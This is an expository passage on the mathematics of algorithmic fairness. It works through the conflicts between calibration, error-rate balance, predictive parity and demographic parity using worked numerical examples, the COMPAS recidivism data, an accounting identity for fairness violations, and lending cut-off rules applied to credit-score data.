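The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so one point must lie on both lines. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and these cross at x = 0, y = 1. Since all scores are between 0 and 1, negatives can average 0 only if they all score 0, and positives can average 1 only if they all score 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and the argument doesn't rule out imperfect prediction.

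Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, draw the same picture with x and 1 − y on the axes, so that each group's line starts at the origin. This makes it easier to see than in the algebra that a calibrated score's two kinds of average error rise and fall together, in a fixed proportion that the group's base rate determines. Moving a cut-off trades false positives against false negatives, but a developer who must keep a score calibrated can't lower one average error by raising the other. Better prediction moves the score along the line toward the origin, and worse prediction moves it away, until at the far end the score gives everyone the group's base rate.

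### An example with two scores

Suppose a model gives only two scores, 0.2 and 0.8, and both are calibrated in groups A and B, which have 600 members each. Half of group A scores 0.8, but only one sixth of group B does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who score 0.8 | 300 | 100 |
| Positives among them | 240 | 80 |
| People who score 0.2 | 300 | 500 |
| Positives among them | 60 | 100 |
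| Base rate | 300 / 600 = 50% | 180 / 600 = 30% |
| Average score of negatives | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Average score of positives | 0.68 | 0.47 |

In group A, 60 negatives score 0.8 and 240 score 0.2, so their average score is (48 + 48) / 300 = 0.32. In group B, 20 negatives score 0.8 and 400 score 0.2, so their average is (16 + 80) / 420 = 0.23. The averages for the positives are calculated the same way.

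The model scores everyone the same way regardless of group, and a score of 0.8 is as reliable for A as for B. But among people who will not be rearrested, members of group A get higher scores on average than members of group B. This happens because more of A's members have inputs that indicate high risk, and some of those people are not rearrested. Group B has the opposite problem, because most of its members who will be rearrested are among the 500 people with low scores.

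If a court treats everyone who scores 0.8 as high risk, the label is right 80 percent of the time in both groups, so predictive parity holds. But the false positive rate is 20 percent in A and 5 percent in B, and the false negative rate is 20 percent in A and 56 percent in B. Such gaps also occur when there are more than two scores. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simulation of 20,000 people with the same two base rates and a score that is calibrated by construction. In that simulation, the groups' error rates differ at every cut-off.

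### Scores and labels are different things to test

In the two-score example, calibration led to predictive parity because everyone above the cut-off had the same score. With more than two scores, it often doesn't. For a calibrated score, the PPV at a cut-off equals the average score of the people above the cut-off, and that average can differ between groups. Suppose the possible scores are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the cut-off is 0.5. If 100 members of group A score 0.9 and 100 score 0.6, the label is right for 150 of 200 people, a PPV of 75 percent. If 20 members of group B score 0.9 and 80 score 0.6, the label is right for 66 of 100, a PPV of 66 percent, even though the score is calibrated in both groups.

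Chouldechova had noted that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity once a cut-off is applied. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, point out that a single cut-off usually has this result, even when the score is each person's true probability given the inputs. By contrast, if the whole distribution of scores satisfies demographic parity or error-rate balance, the label at any common cut-off satisfies it too. An auditor who has confirmed calibration therefore still has to check predictive parity at the cut-off in use.

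Because scores and labels are distinct, a calibrated score can also produce labels with equal error rates, a combination the two theorems seem to forbid. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require the score to be calibrated but only the label to have equal error rates. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, again with base rates of 50 and 30 percent, and a label has false positive and false negative rates of 20 percent in both. In group A, it flags 400 positives and 100 negatives, so 80 percent of those flagged are positives, as are 20 percent of the rest. In group B, it flags 240 positives and 140 negatives, so the shares are 63 percent and 10 percent. If each person's score is the share for their group and label, the scores are 0.80 or 0.20 in A and 0.63 or 0.10 in B. These scores are calibrated within groups, and a single cut-off of 0.5 reproduces the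 labels with their equal error rates.

This does not violate either theorem, because the label fails predictive parity, at 80 against 63 percent, and the scores fail balance, with negatives averaging 0.32 in group A and 0.20 in group B. The combination is not always possible. Reich and Vijaykumar show that in every group, the label's PPV must be at least as high as the cut-off, and the share of positives among people labelled low risk must be below it. The scores above would fail with a cut-off of 0.7, since nobody in group B would count as high risk. More informative inputs make the requirement easier to meet.

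### When base rates are equal, or prediction is perfect

Prediction can be perfect only if the inputs determine each person's outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues assign the same estimated probability to everyone with the same inputs, so that probability would have to be 0 or 1 for every combination of inputs. A questionnaire and a criminal record are far from enough to determine a person's outcome over the next two years.

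Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible but do not guarantee them. Giving everybody the base rate as a score satisfies all three, but such a score is useless to a judge. An informative score can still fail. Suppose both groups have a base rate of 50 percent. The model gives half of A a score of 0.8 and the other half 0.2, but gives the two halves of B 0.6 and 0.4, perhaps because the records on B are poorer. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but the negatives average 0.32 in A and 0.48 in B. Closing this gap would normally mean making the predictions for A worse. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that if everyone with the same inputs must get the same score, deciding whether an informative score can meet all three conditions is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

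Both theorems take base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop this assumption because people who expect a model to classify them may change their behavior. In their construction, an agency first adds randomness to its classifier until the error rates match across groups. It then adjusts the consequences of a classification, such as the size of a fine or a benefit, until both groups comply with the rules at the same rate. Once base rates are equal, error-rate balance and predictive parity both hold. But the same decision can carry a heavier penalty for a member of one group than for a member of the other. The argument is theoretical, and an agency using this approach would need to know how strongly each group responds to incentives.

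Smola and Smola argue that equal base rates would not end disputes over fairness. They prove that if two groups differ at all in the distribution of their inputs, a model can satisfy any finite list of criteria that compare group averages and still violate another criterion of this kind. Any comparison of group averages counts as a criterion, including those that nobody has a moral reason to care about. The result is therefore a reason not to treat passing a list of criteria as proof of fairness, but it is weaker support for the idea that every model is unfair in some way that matters.

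### Approximate fairness

No auditor expects exact equality, so a theorem about exact equality might seem harmless. Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated this with an approximate version. If all three conditions hold to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates differ by no more than f(ε), or the average score of positives is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

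With a tolerance of 1 percent, f is 0.105. If two groups' base rates differ by 12 points, as in ProPublica's data, the score would then have to average almost 0.9 among positives. With a tolerance of 5 percent, f is 0.32, and the theorem places no constraint on the score when base rates differ by 12 points. The bound proves that allowing a small tolerance doesn't remove the conflict, but it is too loose to be of much use in an audit.

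A sharper statement comes from subtracting one group's line equation from the other's. Smola and Smola derive it in a more general form. For a score that is calibrated in groups A and B,

(p_A − p_B) × [x_A + (1 − y_A)] = p_B × (y_A − y_B) + (1 − p_B) × (x_A − x_B).

The bracket on the left is the sum of the two average errors in group A. The right side is a weighted average of the imbalance among positives and the imbalance among negatives. In the two-score example, the left side is 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128, and the right side is 0.3 × 0.213 + 0.7 × 0.091 = 0.128.

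For a weak predictor, the bracket in the equation is close to 1, so the average imbalance is nearly as large as the difference in base rates. For example, if positives in group A score only 0.2 higher than negatives on average, the bracket is 0.8, and a 12-point difference in base rates forces an average imbalance of almost 10 points. As prediction improves, the bracket gets smaller and the imbalance shrinks in proportion to it.

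Loosening the calibration requirement does not necessarily remove the conflict. The proof uses only the fact that a group's total score equals its number of positives, which is a weaker condition than calibration at each separate score. Smola and Smola show that even this condition can be relaxed. The conflict remains if the average score misses the base rate by the same amount in both groups, as when a score overstates everyone's risk by five points.

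### Judges, and models that know a person's race

Both proofs apply to human decisions as well as algorithms. Kleinberg and colleagues define a risk assignment as any rule, random or not, that turns what is known about people into probabilities, whether an algorithm or a system of human decision-makers applies it. Their result is mathematical, and they offer no data on judges. But if a judge sorts defendants into high and low risk by instinct, the high-risk calls are right equally often for both races, and the base rates differ, Chouldechova's identity implies that the judge's error rates must differ too, just as they do for COMPAS. Abolishing risk scores would therefore leave the conflict in place and make it harder to see, because judges seldom write down a probability that anyone could check later.

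The same conflict arises outside the courts. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect test that estimates a person's probability of being a carrier must do at least one of three things: misstate the risk for at least one sex, give non-carriers of one sex higher estimates on average than non-carriers of the other, or give carriers of one sex higher estimates on average than carriers of the other.

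Allowing or forbidding a model to use race does not remove the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. The proof holds for any inputs, even if they reveal race so completely that no combination of inputs occurs in both groups. The two conditions would still be compatible only if prediction were perfect. Knowing race can help with one condition at a time. A developer could use it to recalibrate a score that overstates one group's risk, as PATTERN's general tool does for Black men relative to white men. A court could set a separate cut-off for each group to equalize the error rates, but a high-risk label would then mean something different for each group. More data of any kind eases the conflict only to the extent that it brings prediction closer to perfect.

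### Where demographic parity fits

Calibration also conflicts with demographic parity when base rates differ. Applied to scores, demographic parity requires at least the same average score in both groups, but calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. Even a model that predicted rearrest perfectly would violate demographic parity, because it would label 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B high risk.

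When base rates differ between groups, demographic parity and error-rate balance can both hold only if the label is useless for prediction. The share of a group labelled high risk is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If both error rates are equal across groups but the base rates are not, the shares can be equal only when 1 − FNR = FPR, which means that positives and negatives are equally likely to be labelled high risk. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives the example of a bank that preselects mortgage applicants. A third of its 6,000 older applicants would repay on time, and a tenth of its 2,000 younger ones. In both age groups, the bank picks 30 percent of those who would repay and 30 percent of those who would not. This satisfies both conditions but is no better than picking applicants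 at random.

At a single cut-off, demographic parity is easier to combine with predictive parity. A court could label 20 percent of each group high risk and be correct for 80 percent of the people it labels, even if the base rate is 50 percent in the first group and 30 percent in the second. The difference in base rates would then appear among the people labelled low risk, of whom 42.5 percent would be positives in the first group and 17.5 percent in the second.

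Many legal and professional frameworks rely on demographic parity because an auditor can check it without knowing how anyone's case turned out. Bargh and colleagues, at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, recommend comparing base rates first. If the base rates differ greatly, enforcing equal selection rates will make the groups' error rates diverge, unless the selection is no better than chance.

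## How large the conflict is in practice

Chouldechova and Kleinberg et al. proved that an imperfect score must violate some fairness condition when base rates differ between groups. Their theorems don't specify how large the violation must be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026) answered this question in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* with an equation in which the violations add up to a fixed total.

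### An equation for the total

Let G be 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, Y the outcome (1 or 0) and Z the score. The equation requires the score to be calibrated over the whole population, meaning that the outcome occurs for a share z of all the people who score z. This is weaker than calibration within groups, because a score can overstate one group's risk and understate the other's as long as the errors cancel.

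The equation contains two kinds of gap:

- Miscalibration at score z is the outcome rate in group 1 minus the outcome rate in group 0, among people who score z.
- Imbalance at outcome y is the average score in group 1 minus the average score in group 0, among people with that outcome.

Each gap has a weight. It is the share of the population with that score or outcome, multiplied by q(1 − q), where q is the share of those people who belong to group 1. The product q(1 − q) is 0.25 when the two groups are equally numerous and zero when one of them is absent, so gaps count most where there are many people and the groups are well mixed. The identity is

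weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = MSE × D.

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of (Y − Z)². D is the fraction of positives who are in group 1 minus the fraction of negatives who are in group 1. If every gap is zero, either prediction is perfect (MSE = 0) or the base rates are equal (D = 0), as Kleinberg and colleagues proved.

The proof uses the law of total covariance. When people are sorted into classes, the covariance of two quantities equals their average covariance within the classes plus the covariance of their class averages.

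1. Sort people by score. Inside each class, the covariance of Y and G is q(1 − q) times the gap between the groups' outcome rates, so the average over the classes is the weighted miscalibration. By calibration, the average outcome in a class is its score, which makes the other term Cov(Z, G). Weighted miscalibration is therefore Cov(Y, G) − Cov(Z, G).
2. Sort people by outcome. By the same reasoning, Cov(Z, G) is the weighted imbalance plus Var(Y) × D × s, where s is the average score of positives minus that of negatives.
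3. Cov(Y, G) is Var(Y) × D. Substituting both results gives weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = Var(Y) × D × (1 − s).
4. For a calibrated score, s = Var(Z) / Var(Y) and MSE = Var(Y) − Var(Z). So Var(Y) × (1 − s) is the MSE.

The gaps can be positive or negative, so a positive gap at one score can offset a negative gap at another. The sum can therefore be small even when some of the gaps are large.

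### The COMPAS labels

The identity also applies to yes-or-no labels if each label is replaced by the outcome rate among everyone who has it. In ProPublica's original data on Black and white defendants, 61.9 percent of those labelled high risk and 31.8 percent of those labelled low risk had a new arrest. If these rates are used as scores, miscalibration is the gap in predictive values between the two groups, and imbalance is the gap in their error rates multiplied by 0.301, the difference between the two scores.

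The mean squared error is 0.226. Black defendants made up 66.3 percent of the people with a new arrest and 54.7 percent of those without one, so D is 0.116. The product is 0.0263, and it divides as follows:

| | Gap, Black minus white | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 3.8 points | 0.100 | 0.0038 |
| New arrest among people labelled low risk | 6.1 points | 0.127 | 0.0078 |
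| Labelled high risk among people with a new arrest | 19.7 points | 0.031 | 0.0062 |
| Labelled high risk among people without one | 21.4 points | 0.040 | 0.0085 |
| Total | | | 0.0263 |

The last two weights include the factor 0.301. Error-rate imbalance contributes 0.0147 and the difference in predictive values contributes 0.0116, so the two are closer in size than the raw gaps suggest. The COMPAS label separates people by only 30 points of risk, so a 21-point gap in who gets the label becomes a gap of about 6 points in average score. With Barenstein's corrected data, the total is slightly larger and the two contributions are about equal.

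Meeting either side's standard would have required a trade-off. The next table rearranges the labels between the groups but keeps the overall number of correct and incorrect labels of each kind the same, so the total stays at 0.0263. The second and third columns of figures are hypothetical.

| Black / white defendants | Actual labels | Equal error rates | Equal predictive values |
|---|---|---|---|
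| False positive rate | 45% / 23% | 35% / 35% | 51% / 16% |
| False negative rate | 28% / 48% | 35% / 35% | 21% / 61% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% / 59% | 66% / 55% | 62% / 62% |
| New arrest among people labelled low risk | 35% / 29% | 36% / 26% | 32% / 32% |
| Share labelled high risk | 59% / 35% | 51% / 47% | 65% / 25% |

Northpointe defended COMPAS by arguing that its labels were about equally reliable for both races. Making them exactly equally reliable would have widened the gap in false positive rates from 21 points to 35. ProPublica objected to the unequal error rates, but equalizing them would have opened gaps of about 12 points in positive predictive value and 10 points in negative predictive value. The actual labels fell between these two cases. Equalizing the error rates would also have brought the labels close to demographic parity, with 51 percent of one group and 47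 percent of the other labelled high risk. At this level of accuracy, equal error rates and demographic parity conflict only mildly.

Calling the total "unfairness" needs some care because its two parts burden different people. The error rates disadvantage Black defendants, while the predictive values favor them. Adding the two gaps together in the identity doesn't imply that a point of one is as bad as a point of the other, and Elzayn and Goldin present the identity as a description, not a moral ranking.

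In PATTERN's general tool for men, the miscalibration and the imbalance both disadvantage Black men. Black men have a higher base rate than white men but reoffend less often at the same score, so the miscalibration term is negative and the imbalance must be larger than the total. Correcting the miscalibration would therefore also reduce the net imbalance, so some of the unfairness in a real score can be error that no theorem requires.

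### What accuracy and repairs can change

D depends on the population and the outcome, so a developer who keeps a score calibrated can reduce the total only by lowering the score's mean squared error. Halving the error halves the total. A repair that leaves the error unchanged can only move unfairness from one kind to another, and one that increases the error increases the total.

Elzayn and Goldin illustrated this on COMPAS and three other standard datasets, on income, German credit and a Portuguese bank's marketing calls. They trained four types of model without the protected attribute, adding inputs step by step and recalibrating each model. As the mean squared error fell, the total fell too, staying close to the predicted line. Because the identity is a theorem, this match mainly confirms that samples of this size are large enough to estimate the identity's terms.

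Their second experiment, which is more informative about practice, applied repair methods from two widely used software packages, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. These methods reweight the training data, constrain the training or alter the finished predictions. Those that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other and to lower accuracy, which raised the total of the two. The same happened when the researchers added a penalty for imbalance to a logistic regression. A stronger penalty reduced the imbalance but increased both the miscalibration and the sum of the two. When they penalized only the imbalance among positives, the imbalance among negatives also improved on some datasets, and on COMPAS it moved so far that it changed sign.

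Ordinary training tends to calibrate scores within groups, so if a model has not been adjusted for fairness, most of its total violation of the fairness criteria will often be imbalance rather than miscalibration. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) traces this calibration to low prediction error, which often implies it under very general conditions.

Better prediction may not be possible for every group. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, describes a conflict that involves only one fairness criterion, equal error across groups. Suppose the best possible model errs on 30 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other, because the first group's outcomes are harder to predict. Equal error then requires raising the second group's error rate to at least 30 percent. A model too simple to capture one group's patterns has a similar effect, however much data it gets.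 Than also argues that small samples make disparity unavoidable even when a perfect rule exists. The bound in that theorem is weak, though, because it only shows that the expected ratio of the groups' errors is at least 1/4 in the worst case, where a ratio of 1 would be equality.

### Equalizing one error while keeping calibration

A court might require calibration within groups and only one of the two conditions for error-rate balance, such as equal average scores among people who will not be rearrested. Pleiss and colleagues worked out when this is possible and what must be given up to achieve it.

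Take two groups of 600 people, with base rates of 50 percent in A and 30 percent in B, and a calibrated model that gives everyone a score of 0.9 or 0.1. Negatives average 0.18 in A and 0.129 in B. If nobody can improve the predictions for A, the only way to equalize these averages is to make the predictions for B worse. The method is to pick members of B at random and replace their scores with B's base rate, 0.3. This preserves calibration, because 30 percent of a random selection from B are positives. The share to pick is

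α = (A's error − B's error) / (B's error with no information − B's error).

Here "error" means the average score given to negatives. With no information, everyone in B would score 0.3, so α = (0.18 − 0.129) / (0.3 − 0.129) ≈ 0.30.

The court would thus discard what it knows about 180 members of B, scoring them all 0.3 although about 45 have a 90 percent risk and 135 have a 10 percent risk. Negatives would then average 0.18 in both groups. Among positives, the average score would fall from 0.70 to 0.58 in B but stay at 0.82 in A, doubling the gap from 12 points to 24. The total in the accounting identity would rise by a fifth, from 0.0188 to 0.0225.

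Pleiss and colleagues proved that no method can do better than random withholding. A calibrated score's two average errors rise and fall together, so setting one for B also determines the other. The result also covers weighted sums of the two errors, so a court could equalize a weighted sum instead of a single error, but still only one such quantity.

Withholding information cannot always equalize the groups' error rates. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.2 and the base rates are the same as before, negatives in A have an average score of 0.32, but withholding all information about B would raise the average for its negatives only to 0.30. Pleiss and colleagues concluded that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a relaxed version of both. They also expected most practitioners to object to deciding at random whose record counts, especially in medicine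 or criminal justice.

These limits apply to the average scores. A calibrated score can still produce labels with equal error rates, though Reich and Vijaykumar note that such labels generally differ from the most accurate ones.

### Do small tolerances remove the conflict?

Bell, Bynum and colleagues argued in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that the theorems matter less than people think, because practitioners accept approximate equality. They asked how often false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values can each match between two groups within a tolerance, all at the same time.

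First they counted the combinations of rates that satisfy Chouldechova's identity in both groups, using a grid with steps of one percentage point. With base rates of 30 and 50 percent, no combination gives exact equality. A tolerance of 5 points allows 257 combinations, and 10 points allows 2,269. If both groups had a base rate of 50 percent, the 5-point tolerance would allow 4,696. These numbers depend on the grid, and some of the combinations are useless. In at least 115 of the 257, the predictive value is below 50 percent in both groups, so in the group with the higher base rate, people labelled high risk would have the outcome less often than the group as a whole.

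Replacing predictive value with overall accuracy makes the task much easier. For a tolerance t and a difference d in base rates, with t at most half of d, the workable share of all pairs of error rates is 4t/d − 4t²/d², or 75 percent for a 5-point tolerance and a 20-point difference. But equal accuracy never conflicted with equal false positive and false negative rates. Any label with a 40 percent false positive rate and a 40 percent false negative rate in both groups is 60 percent accurate in both, whatever the base rates.

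Bell and colleagues then used real data on Ukrainian school examinations, Portuguese pupils' grades, loan defaults in Taiwan and diabetes in Bangladesh, as well as census records from New York. For 32 combinations of an outcome and a protected attribute, they used an optimization program to search for a list of people to label positive. At most 70 percent of the list could be true positives, and each group's three rates had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. In 15 cases a suitable list existed at every length they tried, in 14 only at some lengths, and in 3 at none. One of these three was the Ukrainian language examination, where the base rates were 4 percent for girls and 11 percent for boys. That difference is large for such low rates, because the odds for boys are more than double those for girls.

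Dividing people into smaller groups tends to make the task harder. In the census income data, the largest difference in base rates rose from 20 points between racial groups to 30 points between groups defined by both race and sex. The longest workable list shrank from 50 to 35 percent of the sample.

This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, for several reasons:

- The program knew everyone's true outcome when it chose the list. Its success proves that a suitable list exists, not that a model could find one from the inputs. Bell and colleagues leave that question open.
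- The band is wide. Predictive values of 50 and 60 percent pass.
- Short lists make one condition nearly empty. A list that finds 2 percent of the positives in one group and 8 percent in another has false negative rates of 98 and 92 percent, which pass easily, although positives in the second group are four times as likely to be found.
- The test leaves out the outcome rate among people labelled low risk.

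The last omission matters most, as the COMPAS counts show. If the overall numbers of correct and incorrect labels stay the same, redistributing them between Black and white defendants cannot bring the gaps in all three of Bell and colleagues' rates below about 5.7 percentage points. A 6-point tolerance is therefore feasible, but a 5-point tolerance is not. With the gaps at 5.7 points, 38 percent of the Black defendants labelled low risk would have a new arrest, compared with 23 percent of the white defendants labelled low risk. The gaps in the three chosen rates become acceptable mainly because the difference moves into this fourth rate, where the gap of nearly 16 points would account for almost three quarters of the total of 0.0263.

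So approximate fairness on a chosen set of rates is often possible, as Bell and colleagues argue, and a developer should not use the theorems to excuse gaps as large as those in COMPAS. An auditor who accepts a tolerance still needs to check all four rates.

### Outcomes with more than two values

The conflict can disappear when the outcome is a quantity. Elzayn and Goldin give an abstract example that can be adapted to lending. Suppose the share of a loan that borrowers fail to repay is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. The lender can tell from its data only whether a borrower will fail to repay more than half, so its model predicts a loss of 25 percent for one half of borrowers and 75 percent for the other. Group 1 makes up 10 percent of the low-loss half and 90 percent of the high-loss half, but within each half the size of the loss is unrelated to group.

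The groups' average losses are 70 and 30 percent, and the predictions are far from perfect. Yet the model is calibrated in both groups, because borrowers with a predicted loss of 75 percent have an average loss of 75 percent in each group. It is also balanced, because any two borrowers with the same loss get the same prediction.

In the general identity, the total is the covariance between group 1's share of the people with a given outcome and the model's average error at that outcome. When the outcome is yes or no, the total can't be zero unless prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, because an imperfect calibrated score is too low on average for positives and too high for negatives. In the lending example, the errors within each half cancel, so the total is zero. When the outcome is a quantity, a more accurate model can even have a larger total.

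The example relies on the group make-up changing exactly where the prediction jumps, and on the model perfectly predicting whether a borrower loses more than half. Elzayn and Goldin also prove that the impossibility returns if both group 1's share never falls (or never rises) as the outcome increases and the average prediction never changes faster than the outcome. The jump from 25 to 75 percent violates the second condition. Richer outcome data may therefore ease the conflict, but a lender can't assume that they will.

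### Why a longer checklist does not settle the matter

A model can pass any finite list of fairness criteria and still fail another, so checking more of them cannot rule out every difference between the groups. Smola and Smola prove this by representing the difference between the groups as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A model passes a criterion when the arrow has no component in that direction. A finite list covers only finitely many directions, so a nonzero arrow can be perpendicular to all of them. A criterion that points along the arrow will then detect the difference.

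Suppose defendants have 0, 1, 2 or 3 earlier arrests. In group A, each number accounts for 25 percent of defendants. In group B, the shares are 15, 35, 35 and 15 percent. Both groups average 1.5 arrests, and half of each group has two or more, so labelling defendants with two or more arrests high risk satisfies demographic parity. If the court raises the cut-off to three, it labels 25 percent of A and 15 percent of B high risk, which violates demographic parity.

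With only four possible values, a third well-chosen check would have been enough. Similarly, COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, so an auditor can establish whether they have the same distribution in two groups by comparing the shares above each of nine cut-offs. The theorem applies when inputs have unlimited possible values or when nobody has fixed the criteria in advance. Allowing a tolerance for each criterion doesn't avoid the problem either. If m separate criteria each hold to within ε, and a standard measure of the distance between the groups' distributions exceeds √m × ε, some further criterion is still violated.

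In practice, a list of fairness criteria can leave very little undetected. Smola and Smola ranked possible criteria by how much of the variation in the data they capture. On COMPAS, after accounting for the top two, the remaining difference between Black and white defendants was too small to measure. However, those two are statistical constructions, not the familiar fairness conditions. Smola and Smola advise choosing criteria for the people a decision affects, and suggest that error-rate balance may be the priority in criminal justice and demographic parity in hiring.

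## Choosing cut-offs on credit scores

A lender can meet a fairness condition without rebuilding its model by changing whom it approves at each score, for example by setting a separate cut-off for each racial group. Researchers have used credit scores that the Federal Reserve compiled for a 2007 report to Congress to estimate how much several such rules would cost a lender and whether borrowers would benefit.

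### From a score to an approval

As in bail decisions, the best cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a repaid loan earns the lender G and a default loses it L, the lender breaks even when the probability of repayment is L / (G + L). That is 80 percent when L is four times G, and 91 percent when L is ten times G.

To convert a credit score such as 620 into a probability of repayment, the lender has to look up how often past borrowers with that score repaid. The most profitable cut-off is the score at which that rate reaches the break-even point. Approving someone just below it would slightly reduce expected profit, as would rejecting someone just above it. The cut-off does not depend on how many applicants have other scores.

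Default is the bad outcome here, so the false positive rate is the share refused among applicants who would repay, and the false negative rate is the share approved among those who would default.

### Five rules for the same scores

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) compares five lending rules on 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003. The scores range from 300 to 850, with higher scores indicating lower risk, and the data cover Asian, Black, Hispanic and white consumers. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months.

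Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for a prime-rate loan, which corresponded to a repayment rate of 82 percent. Hardt and colleagues took 82 percent as the break-even point, which means a default costs about 4.6 times what a repaid loan earns.

| Rule | How the lender sets the cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each group, the score at which 82 percent of that group repay | 100% |
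| One cut-off for all | The score at which 82 percent of all people repay | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | For each group, the score that approves the same share of those who would repay | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two scores for each group, with random approval between them, so that both error rates match | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | For each group, the score that approves the same share of the whole group | 69.8% |

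The maximum-profit rule uses race explicitly. Repayment rates at a given score differed by race, so the groups reach 82 percent repayment at different scores. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses the same data with a break-even point of 83 percent, which Black applicants reached at a score of about 655 and white applicants at about 600. A lender that cared only about profit would therefore require a higher score from Black applicants. Giving up this practice costs only 0.7 percent of profit.

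With one cut-off for everyone, Black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants who would have repaid. Demographic parity reversed this gap. Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires equal false positive rates but lets false negative rates differ. This criterion cost the lender 7 percent of its profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost.

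These percentages show how the rules rank more reliably than they show how much a real lender would lose. Hardt and colleagues counted defaults on any account because a high default rate makes the differences between the rules clearer. At a score of 620, the chance of default on a particular new loan was only about 2 percent.

### Why one cut-off gives unequal error rates

The population with scores of 0.2 and 0.8, used earlier to prove that calibration and equal error rates conflict, shows how a single standard for everyone produces such different error rates. Here the scores are probabilities of default. If the lender loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, its cut-off is 0.5. It therefore refuses everyone with a score of 0.8, which is 300 of the 600 people in group A and 100 of the 600 in group B.

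As before, the false positive rate is 20 percent in group A and 5 percent in group B. Yet in both groups, every refused applicant has an 80 percent risk and every approved applicant has a 20 percent risk.

To equalize the false positive rates, the lender could also refuse 80 of the 500 people in group B who score 0.2 (16 percent), while still approving everyone in group A with that score. Of the 80 people refused, 64 would have repaid, and nobody in group A would benefit. The lender could instead approve more people in group A, but it would have to lend to 229 of the 300 who score 0.8, most of whom would default. That would reduce its profit by nearly three times as much as refusing the 80 people in group B.

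Economists call this problem infra-marginality. A lender's standard is visible in how it treats marginal applicants, those it is almost equally willing to approve or refuse. Error rates also include people far from the margin, so they depend on how risk is distributed in each group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) concludes that a gap in error rates reveals more about these distributions than about the quality of the decisions. Such a gap can appear even when base rates are equal, if one group has more people at the high end of the risk range.

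This is a good reason not to treat unequal error rates as proof of a double standard. But a single cut-off on a calibrated score does not prove fairness either, as Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) showed in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*. They imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both racial groups, 20 percent of defendants reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a risk score above 30 percent. The official uses criminal records to give Black defendants scores of 10, 20 or 40 percent, but ignores the records of white defendants and gives them all 20 percent. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but only Black defendants are detained.

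Lenders who practised redlining did something similar. They judged applicants by neighbourhood alone and so refused creditworthy people in poor areas. Corbett-Davies and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had deliberately designed a risk score this way, but they noted that carelessness could have the same effect. They recommend inspecting the model as well as its decisions.

Hardt and colleagues similarly concluded that an audit using only scores, groups and outcomes cannot always reveal whether a score relies on race or a stand-in for it. They constructed one population in which the most accurate score does, and another in which it uses only something like wealth, which directly affects repayment. The two populations produce identical data for the audit.

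### Equalizing both error rates

Equal opportunity needs only one cut-off per group. Equalizing the false negative rates as well usually takes some randomness, and Hardt and colleagues explain why with a graph for each group:

1. For every possible cut-off, plot the share refused among people who would repay against the share refused among people who would default. The points form a curve, known as the ROC curve.
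2. Equal error rates require the same point for every group. The groups' curves may meet only at the two ends, where the lender refuses everybody or nobody.
3. If the lender picks at random between two cut-offs for each applicant, it can reach any point on the straight line between them. People above both cut-offs always get a loan, people below both never do, and chance decides for those in between.
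4. With this method, each group can reach any point between its own curve and the diagonal, which represents pure guessing. The lender picks the most profitable point that all the groups can reach.

Under equalized odds, predictions for every group can be no more accurate than those for the group that is hardest to predict. In the credit data, the scores were most accurate for white people, and the lender had to give up that extra accuracy. This is why equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity.

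The next table applies four of the rules to the population with two scores. Profit is in units of what one repaid loan earns.

| Rule | Refused in group A | Refused in group B | False positive rate, A / B | False negative rate, A / B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off at 0.5 | 300 at 0.8 | 100 at 0.8 | 20% / 5% | 20% / 56% | 480 |
| Equal opportunity | 300 at 0.8 | 100 at 0.8 and 80 at 0.2 | 20% / 20% | 20% / 47% | 432 |
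| Equalized odds | 183 at 0.8 | 100 at 0.8 and 39 at 0.2 | 12% / 12% | 51% / 51% | 386 |
| Demographic parity | 300 at 0.8 | 100 at 0.8 and 200 at 0.2 | 20% / 43% | 20% / 33% | 360 |

(For demographic parity, the lender here refuses half of each group. Any equal share between a sixth and a half would earn the same.)

To achieve equalized odds, the lender uses lotteries to approve 117 people in group A who each have an 80 percent chance of default, and to refuse 39 people in group B who each have an 80 percent chance of repaying. Both groups then have a false negative rate of 51 percent, close to the higher of the two rates under a single cut-off.

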